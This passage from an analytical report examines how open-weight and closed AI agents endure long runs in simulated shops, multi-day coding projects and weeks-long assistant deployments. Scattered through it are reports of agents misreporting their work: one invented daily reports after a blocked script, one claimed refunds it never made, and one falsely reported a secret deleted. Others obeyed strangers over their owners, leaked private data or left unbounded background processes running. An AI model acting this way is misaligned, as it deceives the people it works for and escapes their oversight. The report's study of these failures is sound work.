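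The effects of the model and the harness are also hard to separate, because developers train models inside particular harnesses. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on one harness's logs lost up to 29 points in another. An open model could therefore perform worse when moved to a harness with better restarts, so operators should test the combination.

The harness seems to matter most when it gives the agent information the agent can't produce itself, as with the hidden tests in Cuadron and Gupta's repair experiment. Not every job provides such information. An agent porting a program can compare every output with the old version's, but an agent writing market reports has no such reference, and if three copies of it vote, they may all have made the same mistake.

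## The longest runs: simulated businesses and multi-day coding projects

Researchers have built simulated businesses that last hundreds or thousands of steps. They chose businesses because they can score the agent by the money it has at the end, whereas they have nothing to check an agent's market reports against. Developers of open models have also reported real coding runs, the longest of which lasted 16 days. The simulations give every model the same task several times, whereas a developer's report usually describes a single run.

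### A year of vending machines

In Vending-Bench 2, a test by the evaluation firm Andon Labs, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and bargains with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. Deliveries fail or arrive late, and customers demand refunds. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the results, the score is the year-end balance averaged over five runs.

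A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the harness trims the agent's context at 69,000 tokens. The first five balances below come from *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the leaderboard from around May 2026. The last two are from early 2026, for comparison.

| Model | Weights | Final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | closed | $7,204 |
| GPT-5.4 | closed | $6,144 |
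| GPT-5.3-Codex | closed | $5,940 |
| GLM-5.1 | open | $5,634 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | closed | $5,478 |
| GLM-4.7 | open | $2,377 |
| Kimi K2.5 | open | $1,198 |

GLM-5.1 ended with 78% of the leader's balance and more than twice GLM-4.7's, so the best open model improved a lot within a few months. But Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the year. GLM-5.1's balance is 9% of that, and the leader's is 11%.

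The balance also depends on how much a model writes. The simulation charges the agent $100 per million output tokens, and according to the summary, a run produces 60 to 100 million of them. If both figures are right, the agent pays $6,000 to $10,000 in fees over the year, about as much as the best models have left at the end. A model that wrote half as much could finish with thousands of dollars more from the same sales.

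Runs in the original Vending-Bench (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) lasted up to about 2,000 messages. Every model tested had runs that derailed, for example because the agent misread a delivery date or forgot an order. The derailments were not clearly connected to when the context window filled up. The hosting service also affected the results. Kimi K2 Thinking's average net worth rose significantly when Andon Labs reran it through Moonshot AI's own service, according to AIToolly's *Kimi K2 Thinking Achieves Top Performance on Vending-Bench* (2025).

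### Ninety years of online shops

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed results for recent open models. The agent starts with ¥100,000 and runs up to four online shops for a simulated year. It chooses products, bargains with suppliers, ships orders and handles returns. Of the 576 suppliers, 152 are frauds. Each action uses up some simulated minutes of a ten-hour working day, so the agent can't investigate everything.

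When the record reaches 120,000 tokens, the harness deletes the oldest part of it without writing a summary. The agent is told this rule and can save up to 20 notes, which the harness never deletes. A run ends early if the agent goes three turns without calling a tool, or if its bank balance is negative on ten mornings in a row, which counts as bankruptcy.

Fan and colleagues gave 18 models five simulated years each. These are the average results for some of them:

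| Model | Weights | Final assets | Turns | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | ¥1,431,000 | 1,367 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | ¥702,000 | 1,306 | 2 of 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | open (final version) | ¥416,000 | 962 | 0 of 5 |
| GLM-5.2, high reasoning | open | ¥301,000 | 672 | 0 of 5 |
| Kimi K3 | open | ¥265,000 | 878 | 0 of 5 |
| GLM-5.1 | open | ¥226,000 | 852 | 0 of 5 |
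| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview | open | ¥190,000 | 678 | 0 of 5 |
| GLM-5.2, maximum reasoning | open | ¥115,000 | 931 | 0 of 5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | open | ¥70,000 | 1,017 | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | open | ¥1,100 | 800 | 4 of 5 |

(The labels mostly follow the paper, which also counts Qwen3.7-Max as open although Alibaba has kept its weights closed.)

Eighty of the 90 runs reached the end of the year, and the other ten went bankrupt. No run ended because the agent stopped calling tools. This is evidence against the claim that agents collapse without human correction, since each run lasted hundreds of turns and the harness repeatedly deleted the agent's history. Among the models listed as open, only Qwen3.5-Plus ever failed to finish. Kimi K2.6 always finished, but with less money than it started with.

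A simulated year is less work than it sounds, though. GLM-5.2 with high reasoning needed 672 turns, fewer than two per simulated day. Across all models, 72% of tool calls were for shipping orders, moving to the next day, withdrawing revenue and putting stock on sale. Most of this work is routine, and a wrong decision about one product usually doesn't harm the others.

Bankruptcy isn't necessarily a failure of endurance either. Two of GPT-5.5's runs went bankrupt on day 17, because customers' payments take more than a week to reach the shop and the agent had spent its cash before any arrived. In 49 of the 90 runs, the bank balance reached its lowest point in January. Much of the danger is in the first weeks, so the hazard rate here probably falls as the run goes on. This pattern is caused by a tight starting budget, and most coding jobs have no similar constraint.

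GLM-5.2 earned far less at the maximum reasoning setting than at the high one. Each setting had only five runs, but the gap is nearly three times its standard error.

Most agents did not get better at bargaining over the year. When an agent reorders an item from the same supplier, it should pay no more than before, because it already knows a price the supplier will accept. Fan and colleagues measured how much each repeat order cost above the lowest price the agent had paid so far, then compared this with a random ordering of the agent's own prices. A ratio below 1 means the agent did better than the random ordering. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview scored 0.83 and the closed Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.92, while the other 16 models scored above 1. In a separate comparison, 16 of the 18 models captured less of the available discount in the second half of the year than in the first.

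So most agents kept working but got slightly worse at one part of the job. The deleted history may be one cause, since an agent can remember an old price only if it wrote the price down. Agents used only 2% of their calls for notes, and Qwen3.5-Plus, which came last, never wrote any. But the study doesn't test whether better notes would have lowered the prices.

The ranking of open models also deserves some caution, because most of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen team, whose model came first. The prices and suppliers' decisions follow fixed rules, and the code is public, so others can repeat the test. Alibaba's release notes list the same ¥416,252 for the finished Qwen3.8-Max as the paper lists for the preview version. They rank it first and GLM-5.2 second, but in the full table it came fifth, behind four closed models.

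### Agents that stop tending the shop

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao et al., 2026) compares agents with people. The agent starts with 2,000 yuan in cash and a 1,000-yuan deposit, and it can list up to 50 products. It buys a product from the supplier only after a customer has ordered it. Refunds and bad reviews arrive later, so the agent has to connect them with decisions it made weeks earlier.

The agent can act once every 12 simulated hours, or 730 times in the year. Shi and colleagues counted how often it did anything to the shop, then found the 30-day period in which it was least active. An agent that acts at every opportunity scores 100%. They ran each model three times in each of two harnesses: ReAct, which gives the model little beyond the shop's tools, and Hermes, which adds planning, memory and the ability to run code.

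| Model | Weights | Assets, ReAct (yuan) | Assets, Hermes (yuan) | Lowest activity, ReAct | Lowest activity, Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | open | 25,700 | 42,300 | 53% | 63% |
| Kimi K2.6 | open | 25,000 | 24,000 | 11% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | open | 14,500 | 24,700 | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | open | 6,600 | 16,700 | 31% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | 40,900 | 52,900 | 99% | 66% |
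| Qwen3.7-Max | closed | 20,700 | 59,500 | 11% | 22% |

Three people with no online selling experience averaged 217,600 yuan. The best combination, Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes, reached 27.3% of that, and GLM-5.2, the best open model, reached 19%. The three runs behind the 27.3% figure differed so much that one standard error either way covers about 19% to 36%.

Every run covered the full year, as did most of the runs by Fan and colleagues, but many agents gradually stopped tending the shop. In one run, Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 that the shop couldn't recover. It could still have changed products or prices, but it did nothing at 355 of the remaining 523 opportunities. An operator who checked only whether the process was running would have thought the agent was working normally for the rest of the year. A count of actions per week would have shown the problem, though it might also have flagged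 an agent that was sensibly waiting.

However, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Hermes stayed active in 70–87% of its windows all year, and Kimi K2.6 became more active again in the last two months. These agents had no supervisor, so at least some declines end without human help.

Other agents kept working from a false belief. On day 282, Qwen3.7-Max misremembered day 285 as the end of the year and stopped filling empty places in its shop. It noticed the mistake only when the simulation passed that date. In another run, Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model, decided that removing weak products would send more customers to the remaining ones, which was untrue in this simulation. Its shop shrank from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. Restarting either agent with the same notes would probably have preserved the error.

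### What profit says about endurance

Shi and colleagues also ran a simple program that checked the shop daily, removed products with supplier problems and filled empty places with products from the market report. It acted at every opportunity, kept the correct date throughout, and earned 24,500 yuan, or 11% of what the people earned. GPT-5.6 Sol in ReAct was almost as consistent and earned 19% of the human total. Running without lapses therefore explains only a small part of the human result, and most of the rest comes from trading skill.

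The people started with cheap products and gradually tried more expensive ones as their cash grew. The average purchase price of their listed products rose from 43–53 yuan in the first three months to 59–91 yuan in the last three. GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.6 stayed in much the same price range all year. They could still run a shop, but they didn't change what they sold when they could afford more expensive stock.

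A skilled model's earnings can also hide its poor endurance. Qwen3.7-Max earned the most money in the test although its activity in Hermes fell as low as 22%. Four of the eight combinations of open model and harness ended with less money than the simple program, so an operator with a routine business might do better with a few hundred lines of ordinary code.

Different simulated businesses also favour different models. *EcoGym* (2026) combines an open version of the vending business with two new tests, in which the agent earns income as a freelancer or tries to increase an online service's daily users. No model led consistently in all three. If endurance were the main limit on scores, the rankings would probably agree more closely.

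Operators can still use profit to judge whether the whole system did anything worthwhile, which they can't judge from run time. But endurance is better measured by the share of runs that finish, the agent's activity in its worst month, and whether its decisions are as good in the second half of the run as in the first. Recent open models usually finish a simulated year, but they sometimes neglect the work for weeks and mostly fail to improve with experience.

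None of the simulations tests the practical problems of a long run, such as expiring logins and full disks, but the developers' coding runs took place in real time.

### Sixteen days on oh-my-cli

In July 2026, Alibaba had Qwen3.8-Max build a coding harness called oh-my-cli from an empty project. After about 16 days, the project had 265 commits (saved sets of changes), 127 pull requests (proposals to merge changes into the main version) and 151 issues (recorded tasks or faults). These figures come from the Qwen team's release notes, translated in Tabbit's *Qwen3.8 Max* (2026).

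Issues came from user comments, ideas from other projects and faults the agent had found itself. The agent claimed an issue, wrote the code and ran the tests. If the tests passed, it merged the change and took another issue. If they failed, the work went back for repair. A separate monitor checked for stalled tasks.

On average, the agent opened a pull request about every three hours, so the 16-day run was more like a series of small jobs than a single task. The jobs still shared the same code, and a bad early decision could affect everything after it. Splitting the work this way is sensible for a long run because the list of issues is stored outside the model's context, where a restarted agent can use it to find out what to do next.

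Alibaba (2026) describes the run as internal testing, and the release notes don't include the number of attempts. This matters because companies choose which runs to publish. If a run of this kind succeeded one time in ten, a team that made 20 attempts would have an 88% chance of at least one success.

It's also unclear which harness the agent started in. According to the release notes, Qwen3.8-Max assembled the task list, the monitor and the restart system, but some program had to run the model before those existed. The project's GitHub account is called qwen-code-dev-bot, which suggests that the program was Alibaba's Qwen Code. The model deserves less credit if people wrote much of the initial setup.

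According to The Decoder's *Alibaba’s open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks*, the agent worked without human intervention, but some of its tasks came from user feedback. If a user reported a broken command and the agent then fixed it, a person corrected the agent during the run, even if nobody at Alibaba did. Under this report's strict definition, the run counts as unattended only if the agent received no such reports. It might be fairer to describe the agent as unsupervised but guided in part by its users.

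Every change had to pass the project's automatic tests. The agent built the project from nothing, so it presumably wrote most of these tests itself, and Cuadron and Gupta found that tests written by agents barely reduce unnoticed mistakes. The models in their study got about 95% of single requests right. If oh-my-cli's agent did equally well, about six of its 127 pull requests would contain a mistake, and the chance that none did would be under 1%. Such mistakes needn't stop the loop, since a later issue can fix them, but they would make the number of pull requests an unreliable count of working features.

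The project is public, so outsiders can examine more of this run than of most others. Its history should show who opened each issue, whether any human account changed the code, how long the agent went between commits, and how often it undid its own work. Outsiders could also install the program to see whether it works. Nobody seems to have published such an audit, which would be more useful than another report of how many days the agent ran.

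Repeating the run is harder, even though Alibaba released the weights in August as Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. At 4 bits per parameter they would take up about 1.2 terabytes, so a repeat would need a large server. According to Qwen's model card, the open version handles only text, while the hosted Qwen3.8-Max also accepts images and has built-in tools. The open version's default context window is about 262,000 tokens, which operators can extend, while the hosted version's default is a million. The run also began in mid-July, when the model was still a preview, so it may have used a different version from the one people can download.

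Alibaba was both developer and operator, and could have stopped the agent at any time.

### Five days on a research paper

Alibaba reported three other runs by the same model in enough detail to compare.

| Task | Clock time | Amount of work | Check on each attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce and improve on a research paper | 125 hours | over 1,100 operations, 33 training runs | Score on a mathematics test |
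| Enter a machine learning contest | 24 hours | 45 submissions | The contest's own scoring |
| Shrink a chip design | not given | about 500 interactions | Correctness tests and a count of logic gates |

In the longest of these, the agent received a set of graphics chips and a paper on choosing training data, but no code. It spent about 37 hours building the experiments and reproducing the paper's six main results, then about 88 hours testing 18 ideas of its own.

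The agent performed about 1,100 operations in 125 hours, or about nine an hour. An agent on the DeepSWE software tasks makes about 180 tool calls an hour, so it would make 1,100 in roughly six hours. The agent in the longer run probably spent much of the remaining time waiting for training to finish. It still had to return to the right plan after each wait, which is difficult, but it made fewer decisions than the length of the run suggests.

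The claimed improvement on the paper is also weaker than it looks. The agent's best method scored 2.7 points higher than the paper's on AIME24, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so the 2.7-point gain must come from averaging several attempts. The agent also tried 18 ideas. If none were better than the original and chance shifted each measured score with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of the 18 would still appear to win by about 2.7 points on average. If the agent chose its best method using the same test that the release notes report, the result needs a fresh test. The agent's reproduction of the paper's six results doesn't have this problem and is the more convincing part of the run.

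In the contest, the agent had to work out what customers wanted from their messages and screenshots. Its accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.853 over 45 submissions. It beat 458 of 526 human teams (87%), so Alibaba's claim that the model outperformed human participants is true of most teams but not all. This is the best-checked of Alibaba's runs because an outside scorer graded it, although the agent could also use the 45 scores to tune its answers to the scorer.

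The chip design best shows how progress changed during a run. The agent's first working design had 8,298 logic gates. A single change at interaction 22 cut this to 2,010, and by interaction 113 it was down to 907. The final design, after about 500 interactions, had 678. The first quarter of the run produced 97% of the total reduction, but the agent was still finding real savings near the end.

The release notes list no improvement between interactions 252 and 443. A monitor that stopped the agent after 100 steps without progress, a plausible safeguard against bad plans, would have ended the run before the agent removed the last 87 gates. An operator has to decide whether such a gain is worth nearly 200 interactions with no apparent progress.

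### Why these tasks allow long runs

Other developers have reported shorter runs with open-weight models. Z.ai said its GLM-5.1 model could work on one task for up to eight hours. Moonshot AI described a run of more than 12 hours in which Kimi K2.6 rewrote a program for running a small model on a Mac and made it about 20% faster than LM Studio, a popular app for the same purpose.

GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 also have open weights. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that Z.ai designed GLM-5.2 for long jobs and released it under a licence that allows commercial use. Moonshot AI put K3's weights online on 27 July. The simulated businesses and the 20-hour network attack are better evidence about these two models than their developers' accounts of single runs, because other people ran the tests and counted the failures.

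In 2026 Alibaba also reported a 35-hour run by Qwen3.7-Max. The model's weights are not available, and OODA Loop's *Alibaba’s proprietary Qwen3.7-Max can run for 35 hours autonomously* correctly calls it proprietary, but lists of open-model achievements sometimes include the run. The agent had to speed up a low-level program on a chip it had not seen before. AI/ML API, a company that sells access to AI models, reports in *Qwen3.7-Max and the 35-Hour Question* that the agent made 1,158 tool calls and sped up the program tenfold.

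Most of these tasks are unusually suitable for a long run because a program measures the result of each attempt, such as gate count, accuracy, or operations per second. If the result gets worse, the agent can go back to the previous version, so a bad attempt wastes time but doesn't damage the work. In the compounding model, this means the agent repairs nearly every error. An agent whose ideas fail nine times out of ten can continue for days and still finish with a better result than it started with.

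These run lengths therefore can't be used to predict how long an agent will last on jobs without a score. An agent reorganising a company's customer records can't use a score to detect that it has merged two different people's records, and it may not be able to separate them later. Oh-my-cli falls in between, because tests can detect a broken change but can't measure whether a new feature was a good idea.

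Training probably also contributed. The Qwen team attributes the model's ability to run for so long to training on many more simulated jobs, some lasting several days. The Decoder reports that the team's internal score across more than ten tests rose from 0.474 to 0.725 as it added training environments, though the score dipped slightly beyond about 4,000 environments.

### Long runs on closed models

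Reports of long runs on closed models leave similar questions open. OpenAI's coding agent Codex worked for 25 hours on a design tool and wrote about 30,000 lines of code. Bottleneck Labs' experiment with an agent-run business lasted 24 hours, and the agent Horizon ran for seven weeks.

Horizon's run was about three times as long as Qwen3.8-Max's, while the Codex and Bottleneck Labs runs were much shorter. These figures are a poor basis for ranking the models, because a harness that restarts the agent and gives it another job can extend any model's clock time for as long as someone pays for it. The 25 hours spent on one design tool may also have required more consistent decisions than several weeks of separate tasks.

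The simulated shops allow a fairer comparison, because every model had the same harness and the same simulated year. The best closed model earned more than three times as much as the best open one. But closed models accounted for six of the ten bankruptcies, two each for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The leading open models, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview, never went bankrupt.

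## Narrow tasks that repeat for weeks

Much of the work people want to hand over to agents consists of small, independent tasks. If an agent enters 200 invoices a day into a spreadsheet, a mistake on the fourth invoice doesn't make the fifth any harder. Running an online shop for a year, by contrast, is a single long task, because debts and empty shelves carry over from one day to the next.

Suppose an agent gets each step or invoice right 98% of the time. It completes a chain of 200 dependent steps only 1.8% of the time (0.98^200), because one wrong step spoils the whole chain. If it processes 200 independent invoices a day, its chance of a day without mistakes is also 1.8%, but each mistake spoils only one invoice. It still gets about 196 right a day, and this is as true on day 30 as on day 1.

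In 30 days the agent enters about 5,880 invoices correctly and 120 incorrectly. Whether the operator can leave it unattended that long depends on what happens to the incorrect entries.

### Five conditions

Five conditions keep the daily count steady and the mistakes cheap:

- The jobs are separate, so no job uses the result of another.
- Each job starts with a fresh context. The agent gets the standing instruction and the new invoice, but nothing from earlier jobs.
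- A cheap check can tell most good results from bad ones. For an invoice, a program can test whether the lines add up to the total.
- The operator can undo the agent's actions. A wrong spreadsheet row is easy to correct, but a wrong payment may not be.
- The surroundings stay the same, including the invoice layouts, the spreadsheet and the software that runs the agent.

If the check catches 90% of wrong entries and the agent redoes those with its usual reliability, unnoticed errors fall from 120 a month to about 12.

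But checking only that an output file exists misses many failures. *WildClawBench* (2026) examined 300 runs by five models in OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to a user's messages, files and schedule. Some failed runs produced no output file, which a program can detect at once. These runs were concentrated in two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.7. Many other failed runs produced a plausible file that missed key requirements, which can be detected only by checking the file's contents.

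### How common jobs compare

| Job | Separate jobs | Fresh context | Cheap check | Reversible | Stable surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting data from documents | yes | yes | partly, using totals and formats | until someone uses the data | until layouts change |
| Sorting mail | mostly | yes | no | filing yes, replying no | new senders and topics |
| Watching a web page or log | nearly, but needs the last value | yes | for false alarms, not missed events | yes | until the format changes |
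| Scheduled code maintenance | no, all jobs share the code | yes | tests | until release | no, dependencies change |
| Always-on personal assistant | no | often not | rarely | often not | no |

Data extraction comes closest to meeting all five, and the best open models did well on document tasks in Khanal and colleagues' study. Published production data show how much human checking can remain, though they are not specific to open-weight models. The system in *MADP* (2026) had processed 955 documents by January 2026, 97% of them without falling back on older software or manual entry. The 97% does not measure how accurate the extracted data were, and people could still step in to validate difficult cases. A company system in *GUIDE* (2026) sent 28.6% of the rules it extracted to a person for review.

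Even an extraction that counts as successful can contain errors. In *Do LLM-derived text features improve electricity price forecasts beyond document activity?* (2026), reviewers compared the facts a model had extracted with the original texts. For 17 of 20 news articles, the model extracted at least one element that the article didn't support. It did better on formal notices, but 14 of the 75 entries the reviewers could assess were wrong. An operator who assumes 98% accuracy without checking a sample may be very wrong.

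*Measure Before You Train* (2026) suggests that sorting email is harder than it looks. On 231 real emails, four small models running locally assigned the right category 50–69% of the time. A simple classifier that weighs the words in each message was right 79% of the time, and always guessing the most common category would have scored 57%. The labels stored by the inbox's existing system were right 28% of the time. The local models only assigned labels, but an agent that sorts mail has to make the same decision. At 69% accuracy, an agent handling 200 emails a day would misfile about 62 of them.

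Watching a page or log may not need a language model. A few lines of ordinary code can check whether a price has changed or a temperature has passed a limit. A model is useful when the text needs interpretation, for example to decide whether a new notice affects a particular customer. Missed notices are harder to detect than false alarms because they produce no alert for anyone to check.

Scheduled code maintenance has good checks, and the operator can restore an earlier version. But every job changes the same code, and Cuadron and Gupta found that a fresh context doesn't protect the agent from earlier mistakes in that code. An agent that makes 20 updates to the same project is therefore doing a long task, unlike one that does repeated work by updating one component in each of 20 unrelated projects.

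A personal assistant meets the fewest conditions. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), assistants that continuously observe their user never reset. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes OpenClaw as keeping one session per agent across scheduled runs. Monday's mail can therefore affect what the agent does on Tuesday. An operator can instead run scheduled jobs in separate sessions.

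### Short jobs that still fail

Separating the jobs stops errors from compounding, but it doesn't make the agent 98% reliable. *ClawBench* (2026) tested everyday online tasks in OpenClaw, and the open models Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5 succeeded 26.1% and 24.2% of the time. They ranked second and third of eight models, so most of the closed models did no better.

Open models do much better with a harness designed for the job. Salikhov (2026), in *Open models as a gpt-5.4-mini replacement in the Exoskeleton agent*, tested his own agent on 100 separate jobs in a simulated shop, such as completing checkouts, handling refunds and counting stock. In his harness, ordinary code handles the most sensitive steps. These are the average scores over at least three runs:

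| Model | Weights | Score | Cost per 100 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini with GPT-5.4-nano | closed | 0.907 | $1.18 |
| Kimi K2.7 | open | 0.868 | $2.78 |
| GLM-5.1 | open | 0.854 | about $10.80 |
| MiniMax M3 | open | 0.825 | $1.19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open | 0.615 | $3.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | open | 0.553 | $0.82 |

At these scores, roughly 19 of 200 daily jobs would fail with the closed pair and 26 with Kimi K2.7. The comparison favours the closed pair, because Salikhov had tuned the harness to compensate for their weaknesses and did not adjust it for the open models. Host faults also caused one Qwen model to fail 10–14% of its tasks in every run.

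Many failures came at the end of a job. A model would find the right records and then answer in the wrong format, or report a refund that it had never made. Salikhov recommends that the harness accept a report of success only if the corresponding action appears in the log. This check takes little work, and it catches false reports.

Companies seem to have designed their agents with such limits in mind. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 68% of deployed agents ran for fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene. In 16 of its 20 case studies, people had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. The survey is almost a year old, so agents may now run for longer, but it's evidence that companies trusted agents with narrow work.

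### Assistants left running for weeks

Reports of open models in continuous use are rarer and less systematic than benchmark results. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant with about 40 scheduled jobs. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) invited people to try to break six agents. In a trial described in *Deep Personalization* (2026), ten people had a desktop assistant for a week. There are also anecdotal blog posts, including Rob's *Qwen Is Not Yet Ready to Power Local OpenClaw Deployments* and Miller's *My AI Agent Kept Making Shit Up*.

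| Report | Model | Duration | Human involvement | Reported result | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu | Qwen3-235B, with commercial models as backup | 8 weeks | frequent repairs | 22 silent failures | the owner |
| Shapira and colleagues | Kimi K2.5 (four agents), Claude Opus 4.6 (two) | 2 weeks | people started most actions | 11 case studies | the researchers who set it up |
| *Deep Personalization* | Qwen3.5-9B | 1 week | users rated the help | score rose from 0.20 to 0.52 | the developers |
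| Rob (anecdote) | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2 weeks | about 10 conversations, plus configuration work | a flood of unwanted alerts | the owner |
| Miller (anecdote) | DeepSeek V3 | 6 weeks | repeated repairs, not counted | invented daily reports | the owner |

None of them gives the share of jobs that failed, and none describes a run that was unattended throughout.

Wu's record is the most detailed. It lists 22 failures between 9 April and 2 June 2026 that the automatic checks had missed. If each of the 40 jobs ran once a day, there were about 2,200 runs in that time. The error rate could be higher than 1% (22 in 2,200), because a single fault could spoil a job for days and the record leaves out failures that raised an alarm.

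In one incident, a logging mistake put error messages where a nightly job expected notes. The model turned them into a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, and the system sent it to the owner as a routine report. In another, the agent wrote "task complete" into a file that also controlled the assistant. For the next 13 hours, the assistant answered every message with a code that the messaging software removed, so the owner received no replies.

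Wu classifies only four of the 22 failures as the model making things up, and in one of those an ordinary program produced the misleading text after a call to the model had failed. The largest category, with eight incidents, covers forgotten setup steps and broken diagnostic tools. It includes the longest failure, a backup that didn't work for 60 days. The operating system had blocked both the backup and the tools for investigating the problem, and the tools' empty output looked normal.

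The owner found about 70% of the failures by reading what the assistant sent, although the system had 4,286 automatic tests. Wu acknowledges that an unusually attentive owner may explain the high share. Even so, the main safeguard in this system was a person reading the output, which is exactly what an unattended agent lacks. (The owner wrote the paper with help from Claude, which had also helped build and repair the system.)

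Miller had a similar experience with a daily news report. The agent was supposed to run a script that collected articles, but a permission setting blocked it. The agent wrote the reports itself without mentioning the fault, using plausible summaries and links that often led nowhere. Miller noticed because the log times were suspiciously round. The computer's scheduler now runs the script without a model, and Miller says it works reliably. The agent still writes a weekly digest of his notes, which requires a language model.

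Rob's agent repeated a badly specified job for about 52 hours without stalling. The job was to monitor the temperature of his hardware, and he had named it "Critical Only" but set it up to post every report. When he asked for critical alerts only, the agent replied that it was already doing that, and it turned the job off only after he sent a screenshot. He then avoided using the agent for three and a half days. The log contains 384 runs, but one run every 15 minutes would give only about 210 in that time, so the count may include something else.

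The trial in *Deep Personalization* is more encouraging. The assistant offered help while people used their computers, and its score for useful, well-timed help rose over the week, so an always-on agent doesn't necessarily get worse with time. But ten people were rating its help all week, and a score of 0.52 still leaves much room for improvement. Codingfield's *A Week with OpenClaw* (2026), another anecdote, concludes after a week of use that the software "needs constant babysitting".

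### Agents of Chaos

Shapira and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents around the clock on rented machines. Each had email, a chat channel, memory files and the ability to run commands. Over two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail. Four agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) ran on Kimi K2.5, and two (Doug and Mira) ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model.

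Agents on both models followed instructions from people who weren't their owners. A Kimi agent passed on private financial and medical details from its owner's mail. Another reset its owner's email program to protect a stranger's secret, then reported the secret deleted, although the message was still on the mail server. The Claude agents let a stranger fill up their owner's storage and didn't tell the owner. The researchers didn't give both models the same tests, so the results can't show which is safer.

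A researcher asked two Kimi agents to respond to each other's messages, and they kept up the conversation for at least nine days while using only about 60,000 tokens. Even at Kimi K3's output price, that would cost less than a dollar. Background programs that an agent leaves running could last longer. When asked to monitor a file, one agent started two such programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete.

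The agents acted on their own much less than "around the clock" suggests. OpenClaw can wake an agent every 30 minutes or at set times, but these scheduled tasks often failed to start, and a person had to notice and trigger them. An update during the study fixed some of the faults, but the agents still rarely used the scheduler to pursue a goal unless someone told them to, and people started most of their actions.

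Shapira and colleagues set out to find examples of serious failure, not to estimate how often it happens. Twenty people looking for weaknesses will find more of them than would show up in an ordinary week of mail. But a mail agent reads whatever strangers send, so its operator can't assume that nobody will attack it. The agents also resisted some attacks, including fake system commands and instructions hidden in an image.

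### How separate jobs become connected

The figure of 196 successes a day assumes that one day's work doesn't affect the next. Shared memory is the most obvious way this assumption could fail, since a wrong note can cause errors in every later job that uses it. An operator can prevent this by giving the agent no memory, but then the agent can't use what it learned in earlier jobs. Rob's agent had its memory switched off, and he needed three attempts to get his cycling statistics because the agent first connected "ride" with Uber.

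A commenter on Saplin's *Long-Horizon Agents Are Here. Full Autopilot Isn't* (2026) describes a similar problem with about ten agents that maintain a large website every day. Nearly every run looks fine by itself, but over time the agents file mistaken bug reports, write pages in the wrong language and repeat work because they don't check what earlier runs did. These failures come from the state of the website rather than from a long context. This is also an anecdote, and the commenter doesn't name the models.

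Resetting the agent doesn't undo the errors it has already made. If it adds four wrong entries a day to a database and nobody corrects them, the database contains 120 errors after a month and 1,460 after a year. If someone or something corrects a tenth of the remaining errors each day, the number levels off at 4 / 0.1, or 40. A repeated job can therefore keep working for a very long time if corrections keep pace with mistakes. But if later jobs use the database, the errors also lower the agent's success rate, and the jobs are no longer independent.

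Changing inputs cause a different problem because they can make every job fail at once. Suppose the agent gets every invoice right for 49 days, but on the fiftieth day a supplier changes its layout and all 200 entries are wrong. Average accuracy is still 98%, but the operator loses a day's work, and more if nobody notices. Software updates have the same effect. Miller twice found that the agent was writing tool calls as plain text after OpenClaw updated.

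Some inputs change because people want to mislead the agent. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts and 358 GitHub reports about OpenClaw and found 162 posts and 180 reports that described relevant security problems. These counts can't be turned into a failure rate, but they show that the concern extends beyond laboratory tests. An agent that reads invoices from a fixed list of suppliers faces less of this risk than one that reads all incoming mail.

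All these faults do more damage when nobody notices them. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a test with a closed GPT-5-class model in which the service rejected a setting and the harness hid the error. Every task failed after one call, but the log looked plausible. The paper recommends checking that each task makes a minimum number of model calls and that the memory grows. An operator could also add an invoice with a known answer to each day's work, which would reveal a complete breakdown within a day.

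Undetected stoppages would reduce an agent's useful output even if it did its jobs accurately. If an agent typically works for 30 days before a hidden fault stops it, and nobody notices for five days, it works 86% of the time. With a 98% success rate, it would then complete about 84% of the jobs it should have done. Finding the fault within an hour would raise that to almost 98%, without any improvement to the model.

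### How much failure a job can tolerate

The reliability a job needs depends on what a failure costs. If a success is worth G to the operator and a failure costs L, running the agent pays on average when its success rate p satisfies

p > L / (G + L),

leaving aside the cost of running it. If a misfiled newsletter does about as much harm as a correctly filed one does good, the agent needs to be right just over half the time. If a wrong invoice costs 20 times what a correct one saves, it needs about 95%. For a payment where a mistake costs 1,000 times the benefit, it needs 99.9%. None of the ten open models in Salikhov's test would meet the second threshold, but all of them would meet the first.

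An operator may also need every job to succeed. To have a 99% chance of making 200 salary payments without an error, the agent has to be 99.995% reliable on each one, or make about one error in 20,000. Although the payments are independent, all of them must be right, so their probabilities of success multiply as they do for a chain of steps.

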